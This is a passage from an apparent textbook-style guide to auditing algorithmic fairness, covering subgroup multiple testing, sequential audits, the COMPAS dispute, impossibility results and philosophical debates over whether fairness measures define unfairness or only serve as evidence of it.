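The charity may also want to test subgroups other than A and B, such as young men in the north or single mothers in the south. Each further test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the tool treats 20 subgroups alike and the charity runs an independent test on each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" gap is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A newspaper that printed only the worst of the 20 results would therefore report a false alarm as a significant gap about two times in three.

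The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, but this makes real gaps hard to detect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It uses each subgroup's p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there is no real gap. The auditor sorts the p-values of all m subgroups from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with a limit of k/m × 5%. They then flag the last subgroup whose p-value is within its limit and all those before it.

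Suppose the charity tests ten subgroups, and the six smallest p-values are these.

| Position | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.030 |

The last p-value within its limit is the fourth, so the charity flags four subgroups, including the second, whose p-value exceeds its own limit. Ordinary tests at the 5% level would have flagged five, and dividing that 5% by ten would have left only one. The procedure keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subgroups at or below 5%, but any particular flag may still be wrong.

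ELFA combines this procedure with a way of testing gaps that doesn't assume a particular distribution for the data. To test a possible value of the gap, it finds the most nearly equal case weights that would produce that value. If even these weights are very uneven, the value fits the data badly and the interval excludes it. The measure of unevenness is −2 times the sum of log(n × wᵢ), where n is the number of cases and wᵢ is the weight of case i. For a single group, a result above 3.84 rejects the value at the 5% level.

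Tang and colleagues compared ELFA with the bootstrap, a common method that repeatedly resamples the data. In one simulation with two groups and 2,000 cases, ELFA's 95% confidence regions contained the true gaps 94.8% of the time, and the bootstrap's did 90% of the time. A much faster version of ELFA was less accurate when they divided the 2,000 cases among ten groups, and its regions contained the true gaps about 91% of the time.

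They then applied ELFA to COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend and compared precision, the share of these predictions that came true, for Black and white defendants. Precision was higher for Black defendants, with a 95% interval for the gap of 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points. Their abstract refers to a higher "positive prediction rate" for young Black men, which normally means that the tool flags them more often, but they tested how often the flags were right.

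That interval looks too narrow. Its margin of 2 points is about what one would expect for a single share measured on the 2,174 people in this analysis, if the precision for white defendants were already known. But Tang and colleagues estimated that precision from the same data. Allowing for error in both shares would widen the margin to about 4 points, and the interval would then start at about zero.

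In a search through combinations of race, sex and age, ELFA flagged precision for Black men under 25 as more than 1 point higher than for white defendants. When it compared groups with the average for all defendants, it flagged lower precision for women under 25 and white people over 45. The proof that the procedure limits false alarms assumes that the groups don't overlap, so it doesn't cover a search that tests all Black men and then Black men under 25.

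No procedure makes up for having too few people in a subgroup. If the charity divides group A by sex, three age bands and four districts, it gets 24 subgroups with an average of 29 sound applications each. At a false positive rate of 17%, the margin for one subgroup is about 14 percentage points either way. Many subgroups with a serious problem will go unflagged, so the city shouldn't treat an unflagged subgroup as cleared. The charity could collect more cases from the few subgroups it has reason to worry about, such as those that come up most often in its clients' complaints.

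### Auditing in stages

An auditor who stops collecting cases as soon as an ordinary test gives a significant result saves money but raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the charity tests for a gap after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result. If there is no gap, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% instead of 5%, and with 20 batches it is about 25%. The chance rises because each test is another opportunity for random variation to produce a significant result, and the charity stops before more data could reverse it.

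Sequential tests allow repeated looks at the data. Abraham Wald's classic version compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Suppose the charity wants to know whether the tool wrongly flags self-employed people at group B's rate of 4.4% or group A's rate of 17.1%. The test uses the probability of the data under the higher rate divided by their probability under the lower rate. Each wrong flag multiplies this ratio by 17.1/4.4, or 3.9, and each sound application that passes multiplies it by 82.9/95.6, or 0.87. The charity decides for the higher rate if the ratio reaches 16 and for the lower rate if it falls to 1/4.75. If the lower rate is true, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 16 is at most one in sixteen, however often the charity looks.

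Three wrong flags among the first eleven cases would be enough to accept the higher rate, and eleven passes in a row would be enough to accept the lower one. Eleven cases are very little evidence, since even eleven without a wrong flag only rule out rates above about 24%. The test can stop this early only because it considers just two possible rates and accepts a one in five risk of missing the higher one.

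Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, adapt this test to check whether a gap exceeds a tolerance, which they set at 5 points. After each case, they compare the best-fitting pair of rates whose gap is above the tolerance with the best-fitting pair whose gap is within it. They use the same two limits, but the guarantee no longer holds exactly because they choose the rates to fit the data, so they report how often the test was right in practice.

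The audited systems predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and the two groups were men and women. The auditor saw only the decisions, or also saw either the scores or the logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into scores. The table shows the number of cases used, averaged over 20 runs, for one of the models on two standard datasets, ACS and Adult.

| Dataset and measure | True gap | Decisions | Scores | Logits |
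|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, share predicted to be high earners | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult, share predicted to be high earners | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| ACS, share of high earners recognised | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329 |
| Adult, share of high earners recognised | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 2,757 | 2,512 |

The savings are large when the gap is far from the tolerance. When the gap was 7.5 points, only 2.5 above the tolerance, 80% of the audits based on decisions ended without a result. Wrong verdicts were rare, so the main drawback of stopping early was that the auditor often got no verdict. A fixed-sample audit of the same data was right every time, but the comparison favors it because its sample contained all 3,362 cases that Pitsiorlas and colleagues had used to calculate the correct answer.

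Using scores or logits reduced the number of cases needed in some settings and increased it in others. It also means that the auditor tests for a gap in average scores or logits, which can exist even when the system flags both groups equally often.

### Choosing the most informative cases

An auditor can also save queries by choosing which cases to send. Hartmann and colleagues' method, BAFA, does this for language models that score texts for a property such as toxicity. It estimates the gap between two groups in AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen text with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it.

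BAFA starts with a small sample from both groups and trains two small language models to match the audited system's scores on it within a set tolerance. Within that tolerance, one model maximizes the gap between the groups and the other minimizes it. The true gap should lie between these two values. BAFA then queries the audited system on the texts where the two models disagree most, retrains them and repeats this until the range is narrow enough.

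Hartmann and colleagues compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which draws cases at random within each group. The target was the average error, on a scale where 1 is a perfect AUC.

| Audited system | Target error | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment classifier, made unfair on purpose | 0.02 | 144 queries | 5,956 queries |
| The same classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, matching biographies to jobs | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
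| The same model | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving, by a factor of 41, comes from a system with a large artificial gap and a strict target. For GPT-4.1-mini, the factor was 5 at the strict target and only 1.4 at the looser one, and BAFA's estimates were worse than those from random sampling for roughly the first 100 queries. An auditor doesn't know the true gap, so they can't measure the error and have to use the width of BAFA's range to decide when to stop. This range contained the true gap more than 95% of the time for the comment classifier, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which is very different from the small models that imitate it. Hartmann and colleagues warn against treating the range as a guarantee in such cases.

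BAFA would not help the charity much. It assumes that the auditor already has the ground truth and group membership for every case and needs to limit only the number of queries to the system. Running the city's tool on another application takes almost no effort, while a caseworker may need hours to find out whether the application is sound. The charity would save more of the caseworkers' time by choosing which applications to have checked. It would then have to record how likely each application was to be chosen and use those probabilities to weight the results, because a sample that deliberately includes many doubtful applications will otherwise give the wrong error rates.

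## Reading differences in error rates between groups

The city's tool wrongly flags sound applications more often in group A than in group B. The charity can rule out chance as the reason, but it still doesn't know what causes the gap. The tool may apply a stricter standard to group A, or caseworkers may have looked harder for faults in one group than in the other. The groups may also differ in a way that would lead any reasonably accurate tool to make unequal errors.

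### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about such a gap concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk score for American defendants. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), Larson, Mattu and colleagues at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, describe their audit of its use in Broward County, Florida, where officials used the scores mainly to decide whether to release or detain people before trial. They used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They then searched court and jail records by name and date of birth to see who was arrested again within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor offences. When they checked 400 random cases, they found errors in 3.75%.

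They counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" because the tool's developer, Northpointe, had written that supervision agencies pay more attention to scores in this range. These are their counts for Black and white defendants.

| | Black, higher risk | Black, low risk | White, higher risk | White, low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 1,369 | 532 | 505 | 461 |
| No new arrest | 805 | 990 | 349 | 1,139 |

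The false positive rate was 44.8% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.5% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate was 28.0% for Black defendants and 47.7% for white defendants. The journalists concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The gap in false positive rates remained when only scores of 8 or more counted as high risk, at 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

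Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected this conclusion because precision was similar for both groups, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white ones. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also defended the tool, arguing that it was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested about equally often. Northpointe dismissed the wrong predictions as of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". A judge who sees a defendant's score can't know whether that defendant will reoffend, and so needs to know how often people with that score do.

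ProPublica replied that the tool looks different to defendants who won't reoffend and want to know their chance of getting a high score anyway. It added that COMPAS had put 59% of Black defendants in the higher-risk category, though only 51% had a new arrest, while it had put 35% of white defendants in that category, though 39% had a new arrest. But the reply also mixed up two denominators when it stated that 45% of Black higher-risk defendants and 23% of white ones were misclassified. Those are the shares of people without a new arrest who had a higher-risk score. Of the people with a higher-risk score, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest.

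### How both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the figures quoted by the two sides are tied together. If p is the base rate, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

The formula follows from counting wrong flags. In group A, 300 applications are faulty and the tool flags 60% of them, or 180. Precision is 60%, so these 180 correct flags come with 120 wrong ones. Group A has 700 sound applications, so the false positive rate is 120/700, or 17.1%. The same steps give 4.4% in group B. Precision and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, so the whole gap comes from p/(1 − p), which is 0.43 in group A and 0.11 in group B.

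For COMPAS, the false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. This ratio is the product of three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 because COMPAS gave higher-risk scores to a larger share of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, and 0.85 because its precision was slightly higher for Black defendants. These factors don't explain why the gap exists, because the formula is true of any tool, fair or unfair.

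Recorded criminal histories account for some of the gap. Chouldechova found that, among defendants without a new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk score were about 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

She also showed that if a high score led to a harsher penalty, the difference in average penalty between Black and white defendants who don't reoffend would equal the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high score added a year in prison, Black defendants without a new arrest would serve about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts. If a high score brought extra support instead, the same gap would favour Black defendants.

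### Two impossibility results

The formula implies that if two groups have different base rates and the same precision, they cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The only exceptions are tools that never flag anyone wrongly or never flag anyone correctly. Chouldechova concludes that a designer has to let at least one of the three measures differ between the groups.

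If the city kept precision at 60% but reduced group A's false positive rate to 4.4%, the tool could find only 47 of the group's 300 faulty applications. If the tool instead missed 40% of faulty applications and wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones in both groups, precision would be 72% in group A and 40% in group B. Caseworkers would then have reason to take flags in group B less seriously.

COMPAS would have missed about 70% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, instead of 28%, if its precision and false positive rate had both been equal across groups. Chouldechova thinks letting precision differ may be better in some cases, and calculates that even a small difference allows many more combinations of error rates.

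Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone chooses a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People without the property have the same average score in both groups.
- People with the property have the same average score in both groups.

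All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Let x be the average score of people without the property and y the average score of people with it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, or p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x. If x and y are the same in both groups but p is not, the equation holds for both groups only when x is 0 and y is 1, meaning the scores are never wrong. In the city's example, if sound applications had an average score of 0.1 in both groups, faulty ones would need an average of 0.77 in group A and 0.1 in group B.

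Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the conditions can't all hold even approximately unless the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result also applies to human judgement, so replacing the tool with caseworkers who estimate each application's risk would not avoid the problem. It doesn't determine which condition to give up, and a vendor can't use it to excuse every gap, however large.

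### Averages and borderline cases

To find out whether group A faces a stricter standard, the charity needs to know how likely each flagged application was to be faulty. The table shows two ways the tool's results could have come about.

| Standard | Decision | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both groups | Flagged | 300 with a 60% chance of a fault | 100 with a 60% chance |
| Same for both groups | Passed | 700 with a 17% chance | 900 with a 4% chance |
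| Stricter for group A | Flagged | 150 with an 80% chance and 150 with a 40% chance | 100 with a 60% chance |
| Stricter for group A | Passed | 700 with a 17% chance | 50 with a 40% chance and 850 with a 2% chance |

Both versions have the same precision and error rates. In one, the tool treats equally risky applications alike, yet its false positive rate is almost four times as high in group A as in group B. In the other, the tool flags an application with a 40% chance of a fault if it comes from group A but passes it if it comes from group B.

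Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Cases at the margin, close to the threshold, show which standard the tool applies, but error rates are averages that include many cases far from the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) therefore argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a gap in error rates reflects how risk is distributed in each group more than the quality of the decisions.

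Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with the Broward data, in which 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were arrested for a violent offence after their release. Suppose society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies detaining anyone whose risk is above 25%. The best thresholds for equalising false positive rates would then be 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these figures the other way round, which contradicts its statement that white defendants would face the stricter threshold.) A court using these thresholds would detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this could harm both groups, because the victims of violent crime often come from the offender's own community. Their argument assumes that detention harms everyone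 about equally, which they accept may be false.

A false positive rate can also fall without people being treated any better. If 700 more people from group A submitted very simple, sound applications and the tool passed them all, the group's false positive rate would drop from 17.1% to 8.6%, but the same 120 people would still be wrongly flagged. A high rate also doesn't prove that the tool has worse information about a group. Corbett-Davies and Goel's model of violent reoffending ranked risk about equally well within each group, with an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. To equalise false positive rates by making the scores for Black defendants less accurate, they had to reduce the AUC for Black defendants to 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing.

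Calibration, which Flores and colleagues relied on, doesn't prove equal treatment either. The city could give everyone in group A a score of 0.3 and everyone in group B a score of 0.1, matching each group's base rate. These scores would be calibrated, but a threshold of 0.2 would flag all of group A and none of group B. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, in which banks judged applicants by their neighbourhood and ignored their income and credit history.

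A failure of calibration is still informative. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, about as often as men with a score of 5. Men with a score of 7 reoffended more than 60% of the time. A judge who detained everyone with a score of 7 or more would hold women to a stricter standard than men.

### Outcome tests and threshold tests

Police officers don't record a risk score before they search a car, so researchers have to infer their standard from the results. A benchmark test, which compares how often officers search each group, isn't enough because the groups may differ in ways that officers can see and researchers can't. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) gives evasive behaviour as an example.

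The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing how often decisions about each group succeed. If searches of Black drivers turn up drugs or weapons less often than searches of white drivers, officers may be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence. This outcome test doesn't require knowing everything the officer saw, but infra-marginality affects it too. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) imagine white drivers who have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers who have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone with more than a 10% chance apply the same standard to both groups, yet 75% of their searches of white drivers succeed and only 50% of their searches of Black drivers do.

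Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test to estimate the standard itself. It assumes that an officer sees a driver's probability of carrying contraband, searches if this exceeds a threshold for the driver's race, and then finds contraband with that probability. For each race in each police department, the test has to estimate the threshold, the average probability and how widely the probabilities vary, but the data include only the search rate and the success rate. The test therefore assumes that the average and the spread each combine one component for race with one for the department. With four races and 100 departments, this reduces 1,200 unknowns to 606, fewer than the 800 observed rates.

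They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

| Driver | Search rate | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Becker's outcome test suggests discrimination against Asian drivers, but the threshold test gives them nearly the same threshold as white drivers. In Raleigh, officers found contraband in 16% of their searches of Black drivers and 13% of their searches of white drivers, which indicates discrimination against white drivers under the outcome test. But the estimated thresholds were 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests discrimination against Black drivers. One possible explanation is that officers in Raleigh were three times as likely to search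 Black drivers as white drivers on the grounds that they had seen suspected contraband. Such searches usually have a high success rate.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, point out that the threshold test's results are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone don't determine them. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) notes that using the test properly also takes considerable statistical knowledge.

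Gaebler and Goel's alternative needs only search rates and success rates. If officers search one group more often and those searches succeed less often, Gaebler and Goel conclude that the group faces a lower threshold. If the two comparisons conflict, the result is inconclusive. They prove that at least one of the comparisons must be right if the share of people who belong to a given group steadily rises or steadily falls as risk increases. In data on 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022, their test suggested discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32.

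The condition matters because both comparisons can agree and still be wrong. Simoiu and colleagues described a case in which officers searched one group more often and with less success, even though the other group faced the lower threshold. This could happen because guilty and innocent people were easier to tell apart in the other group. Simoiu and colleagues called the case quite ordinary, but Gaebler and Goel, one of whom worked on both papers, found that their condition held approximately in data on lending, law school, bail and police stops. They could check it only roughly, however, because they had to estimate the risks from the variables available to them.

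This test is inconclusive for both COMPAS and the city's tool. COMPAS gave Black defendants higher-risk scores more often, but those scores were right slightly more often. The city's tool flags group A three times as often as group B, with the same precision for both groups.

### Base rates that reflect unequal attention

All these comparisons rely on recorded outcomes, and the records may be more complete for one group than for another. COMPAS is supposed to predict new offences, but ProPublica could count only arrests. Chouldechova cites federal figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people with no new arrest may have reoffended. If police are more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, some of the recorded difference in base rates comes from policing.

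Suppose 300 applications in each of the city's groups are faulty, but caseworkers find only 100 of those in group B because they check that group less carefully. Of the 200 faulty applications they miss, the tool flagged 20 and passed 180.

| Measure | Group A | Group B, as recorded | Group B, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 17.1% | 4.4% | 2.9% |
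| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 73% |

The city would attribute the gap in false positive rates to different base rates, although the true base rates are the same. It might cite equal precision as a defence, but that would also result from the caseworkers' habits. No one could detect this from the recorded figures, because they all come from the same labels.

Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that unequal arrest rates can distort a risk score, particularly for minor drug offences. They recommend predicting arrests for violent offences, which researchers believe are less affected. The gap in the COMPAS data remains with this outcome. For violent offences, Larson and colleagues found false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that the differences in recorded risk are real and partly caused by past discrimination, and that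 it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for identifying them accurately. The strength of this argument depends on the evidence that arrests for violent offences measure violent offending equally well in both groups.

### The error in ProPublica's data

ProPublica published its data, and many researchers used them without noticing a mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by plotting the dates when defendants were scored. The journalists' two-year file included people who had either two years of follow-up or a new arrest within two years. Anyone scored after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up when the data ended, so the file included these people only if they had a new arrest. They made up 998 of the 7,214 defendants in the file. Without them, the share with a new arrest falls from 45.1% to 36.2%.

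| Measure | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 30.2% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 54.6% | 59.1% | 48.6% |

The false positive rate didn't change, because it counts only people without a new arrest, and the mistake had not added any of them. The false negative rate counts only people with a new arrest. It hardly changed because 62% of the 998 extra people had a higher-risk score, close to the 63% among the others with a new arrest. Precision fell because it combines people with and without a new arrest, and the original file contained too many people with one.

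ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds in the corrected data, but its claim that COMPAS underestimated reoffending by white defendants does not, since 32% of them had a higher-risk score and 30% had a new arrest. Northpointe's defence also became weaker, because the correction widened the gap in precision from 4 percentage points (95% interval about 0 to 8) to 6 (about 2 to 10). Higher-risk scores were right less often for white defendants, but this does not show bias against them, because precision is also an average.

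An auditor's mistake in selecting cases can distort some measures and leave others correct. If the sample includes too many people with a certain outcome, error rates calculated within each outcome can still be correct, provided the extra people have typical scores. If it includes too many people who received a certain decision, precision can still be correct while the error rates are wrong. Suppose the charity's file contained all the flagged applications but only a random half of those that passed. Precision would still be 60% in both groups, but the false positive rate in group A would appear to be 29.3% instead of 17.1%.

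### What to check when there is a gap

The charity should start with the data, because a mistake there can spoil every later comparison.

1. It should confirm that applications entered its file by the same rule, whatever the tool decided and whatever the caseworkers found. Plotting the cases by date, as Barenstein did, is a cheap way to find a faulty rule.
2. It should have caseworkers recheck a random sample from each group without knowing what the tool decided. If they find many more missed faults in group B than in group A, the recorded base rates are unreliable.
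3. It should put the base rate, precision and false negative rate for each group into Chouldechova's formula to see which of them differ. In the city's example, only the base rates do.
4. It should ask the city for the scores and compare applications just above the threshold. If 40% of these are faulty in group A and 60% in group B, the tool is stricter with group A. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power takes about 95 borderline applications per group.
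5. If the city won't release the scores, the charity can compare flagging rates and precision together, as Gaebler and Goel do, and should report conflicting results as inconclusive.
6. Even if borderline applications are equally likely to be faulty, it should ask whether the tool ignores information that would clear people in group A. If recent changes in working hours explain many of the group's wrong flags, the city could reduce the gap by recording them, without setting a different threshold for each group.

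If a gap remains after all these checks, the charity has to decide whether the gap is unfair in itself or only evidence of some other unfairness.

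## Whether a fairness measure defines unfairness or is only evidence of it

The charity knows that the tool wrongly flags 17.1% of the sound applications in group A and 4.4% of those in group B. What it can conclude depends on whether equal false positive rates are necessary for fairness, sufficient for it, or both. If they are necessary, every fair tool has them, so the gap by itself proves that the city's tool is unfair. If they are sufficient, the city could make the tool fair by adjusting it until the two rates match. If equal false positive rates define fairness, they are both necessary and sufficient for it.

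Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* observes that people often rely on one of these assumptions without stating it. ProPublica inferred that COMPAS was biased from its unequal error rates, which assumes that equal error rates are necessary for fairness. Engineers who train a model to be as accurate as possible while keeping its error rates equal assume that equal error rates are sufficient. The impossibility results make it hard to treat every measure as necessary. No imperfect tool can satisfy all the measures when base rates differ, so either no such tool is fair or some of the measures are not necessary.

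### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that violating some fairness measures does not by itself make a predictor unfair. To show this for a given measure, he needs only one clearly fair predictor that violates it.

Suppose everyone gets a coin at random and goes at random to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor uses that chance as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

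Room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly in these proportions, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads (9 + 1 in room A, 6 + 4 in room B), so the base rate is 50% in both.

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
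| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

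Ten of the eleven measures Hedden considers differ between the rooms. The eleventh, calibration, holds because the chance of heads matches the score in both rooms. The differences arise because Room B has more coins whose chance of heads is close to 0.5, and these are harder to predict. The base rates are equal, so they can't explain the differences. Hedden takes fairness to mean that nobody is worse off because of their group, and he concludes that none of the ten measures is necessary for it.

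He admits that the case is unrealistic, since rooms are not the basis of historical oppression and don't shape people's lives. But one counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity, and he adds a more general one. If we randomly divide the people scored by any calibrated tool between two rooms, the error rates in the rooms can differ, even though the tool can't have treated anyone worse because of their room. This is true even if the tool's inputs reflect an unjust society.

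### Replies to the coin case

A coin's label describes that coin alone, and anyone could check it by tossing the coin many times. A court can't check a defendant's risk by releasing him repeatedly, so it estimates the risk from what similar people did. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, argue that this difference matters morally, because people have some claim to be treated as individuals. If so, predictions from other people's data may need to meet additional conditions to be fair, such as equal error rates. Hedden's coin case doesn't rule this out, because it involves no such predictions.

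Fleisher alters the case to meet this objection. In the new version, a factory makes coins in runs, all the coins in a run have the same bias, and the labels come from tosses of other coins in the run. The predictor now relies on data about other people's coins and still seems fair. But the label is right about each coin because the coins in a run are identical. Applicants who get the same score from the city's tool may differ. If it gives 100 applicants a score of 0.3, some may be much more likely than others to have made a mistake, and a careful applicant might object to sharing a score with careless ones. The variant shows that using other people's data does not by itself make equal error rates necessary, but it doesn't answer the careful applicant's objection.

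*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2024) gives a counterpart to the coin case with real social groups, adapted from an example by the philosopher Fabian Beigang. Courts treat youth as evidence of guilt because young people commit more violent crime. In one county Christians tend to be younger than Muslims, and in another they tend to be older. Other things being equal, courts will wrongly convict Christians more often in the first county and Muslims more often in the second. If unequal error rates proved bias, the same rule would be biased against both religions, even though religion does not influence the verdicts.

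Hedden defends calibration by arguing that a score should be equally good evidence about a person whatever their group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that this depends on which groups one compares. Suppose 60% of the city's applications with a score of 0.6 are faulty in both group A and group B, but the share is 80% for self-employed people and 40% for employees. The score is then calibrated across groups A and B but not across self-employed people and employees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Hu argues that only a perfectly accurate tool could be calibrated for every possible grouping, so calibration for one pair of groups doesn't give a score the same meaning for everyone.

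In Fleisher's counterexample to calibration, a city gives every house the maximum score for lead paint. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so the same score corresponds to a higher risk for them, but nobody has grounds for complaint because removing the paint is cheap and missing it could poison a child. Hedden could answer that the city has made a fair decision to treat every house, and that the score is no longer a prediction. This fits his view that a prediction can be fair or unfair regardless of how it is used.

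The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposes a different necessary condition, base-rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. The rationale is that only a corresponding difference between the groups can justify a difference in treatment. Hedden's predictor meets this condition, with an average score of 0.5 in both rooms. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that the condition is strictly weaker than calibration. If the city gave everyone in group A a score of 0.4 and everyone in group B a score of 0.2, the difference would match the base rates of 30% and 10%, even though every score would be ten percentage points too high. Even this weaker condition is incompatible with equal false positive and false negative rates, except in trivial cases.

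Eva's condition rules out treating groups alike when their risks differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that fairness sometimes requires this, as when airport staff screen every passenger's bags even though some are more likely than others to carry something forbidden. The city that gives every house the same score for lead paint also violates the condition.

### Hellman on grounds for suspicion

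Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, separates questions about what to believe from questions about what to do. A doctor recommended rabies shots for a baby who had been in a house with a bat, even though the doctor thought rabies very unlikely, because the disease is fatal without prompt treatment. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one. Precision helps someone decide how much to believe a flag. Because fairness mostly concerns action, Hellman looks at how a tool balances false positives against false negatives.

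She invents a test for a disease and applies it to 100 Greens and 100 Blues.

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, positive result | 60 | 16 |
| Healthy, positive result | 20 | 5 |
| Sick, negative result | 6 | 22 |
| Healthy, negative result | 14 | 57 |
| Precision | 75% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 59% | 8% |
| False negative rate | 9% | 58% |

The false positive rate divided by the false negative rate is about 6.5 for Greens and 0.14 for Blues. A parole board using a tool with these results would appear to worry more about releasing dangerous Greens than about detaining harmless ones, and the reverse for Blues. Weighing the errors differently by group would be unfair, but the ratios don't prove that anyone did so. They can differ just because 66% of Greens have the disease and only 38% of Blues do.

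Hellman concludes that unequal ratios are "suggestive of unfairness", particularly when the group has suffered past mistreatment. They give an auditor reason to check more carefully whether the base rates are accurate, and to ask whether the tool compounds an earlier injustice. A parole board that counts childhood abuse against a prisoner may predict accurately, but it makes the prisoner suffer again for someone else's wrong.

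For the city's tool, the ratio is 0.43 in group A and 0.11 in group B. Suppose the labels are accurate and the threshold is the same for everyone, but group A makes more mistakes because the city prints the form only in a language that many of its members read poorly. The tool then delays payments to people the city has already put at a disadvantage. Equalising the ratios would not change the form, but translating it might remove both the disadvantage and the delays.

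Hellman and Hedden disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hedden accepts that violating one of his ten measures may be some evidence of unfairness. He would place the form's unfairness outside the algorithm and, like Hellman, he thinks the best remedy may lie there.

### Fleisher's evidence account

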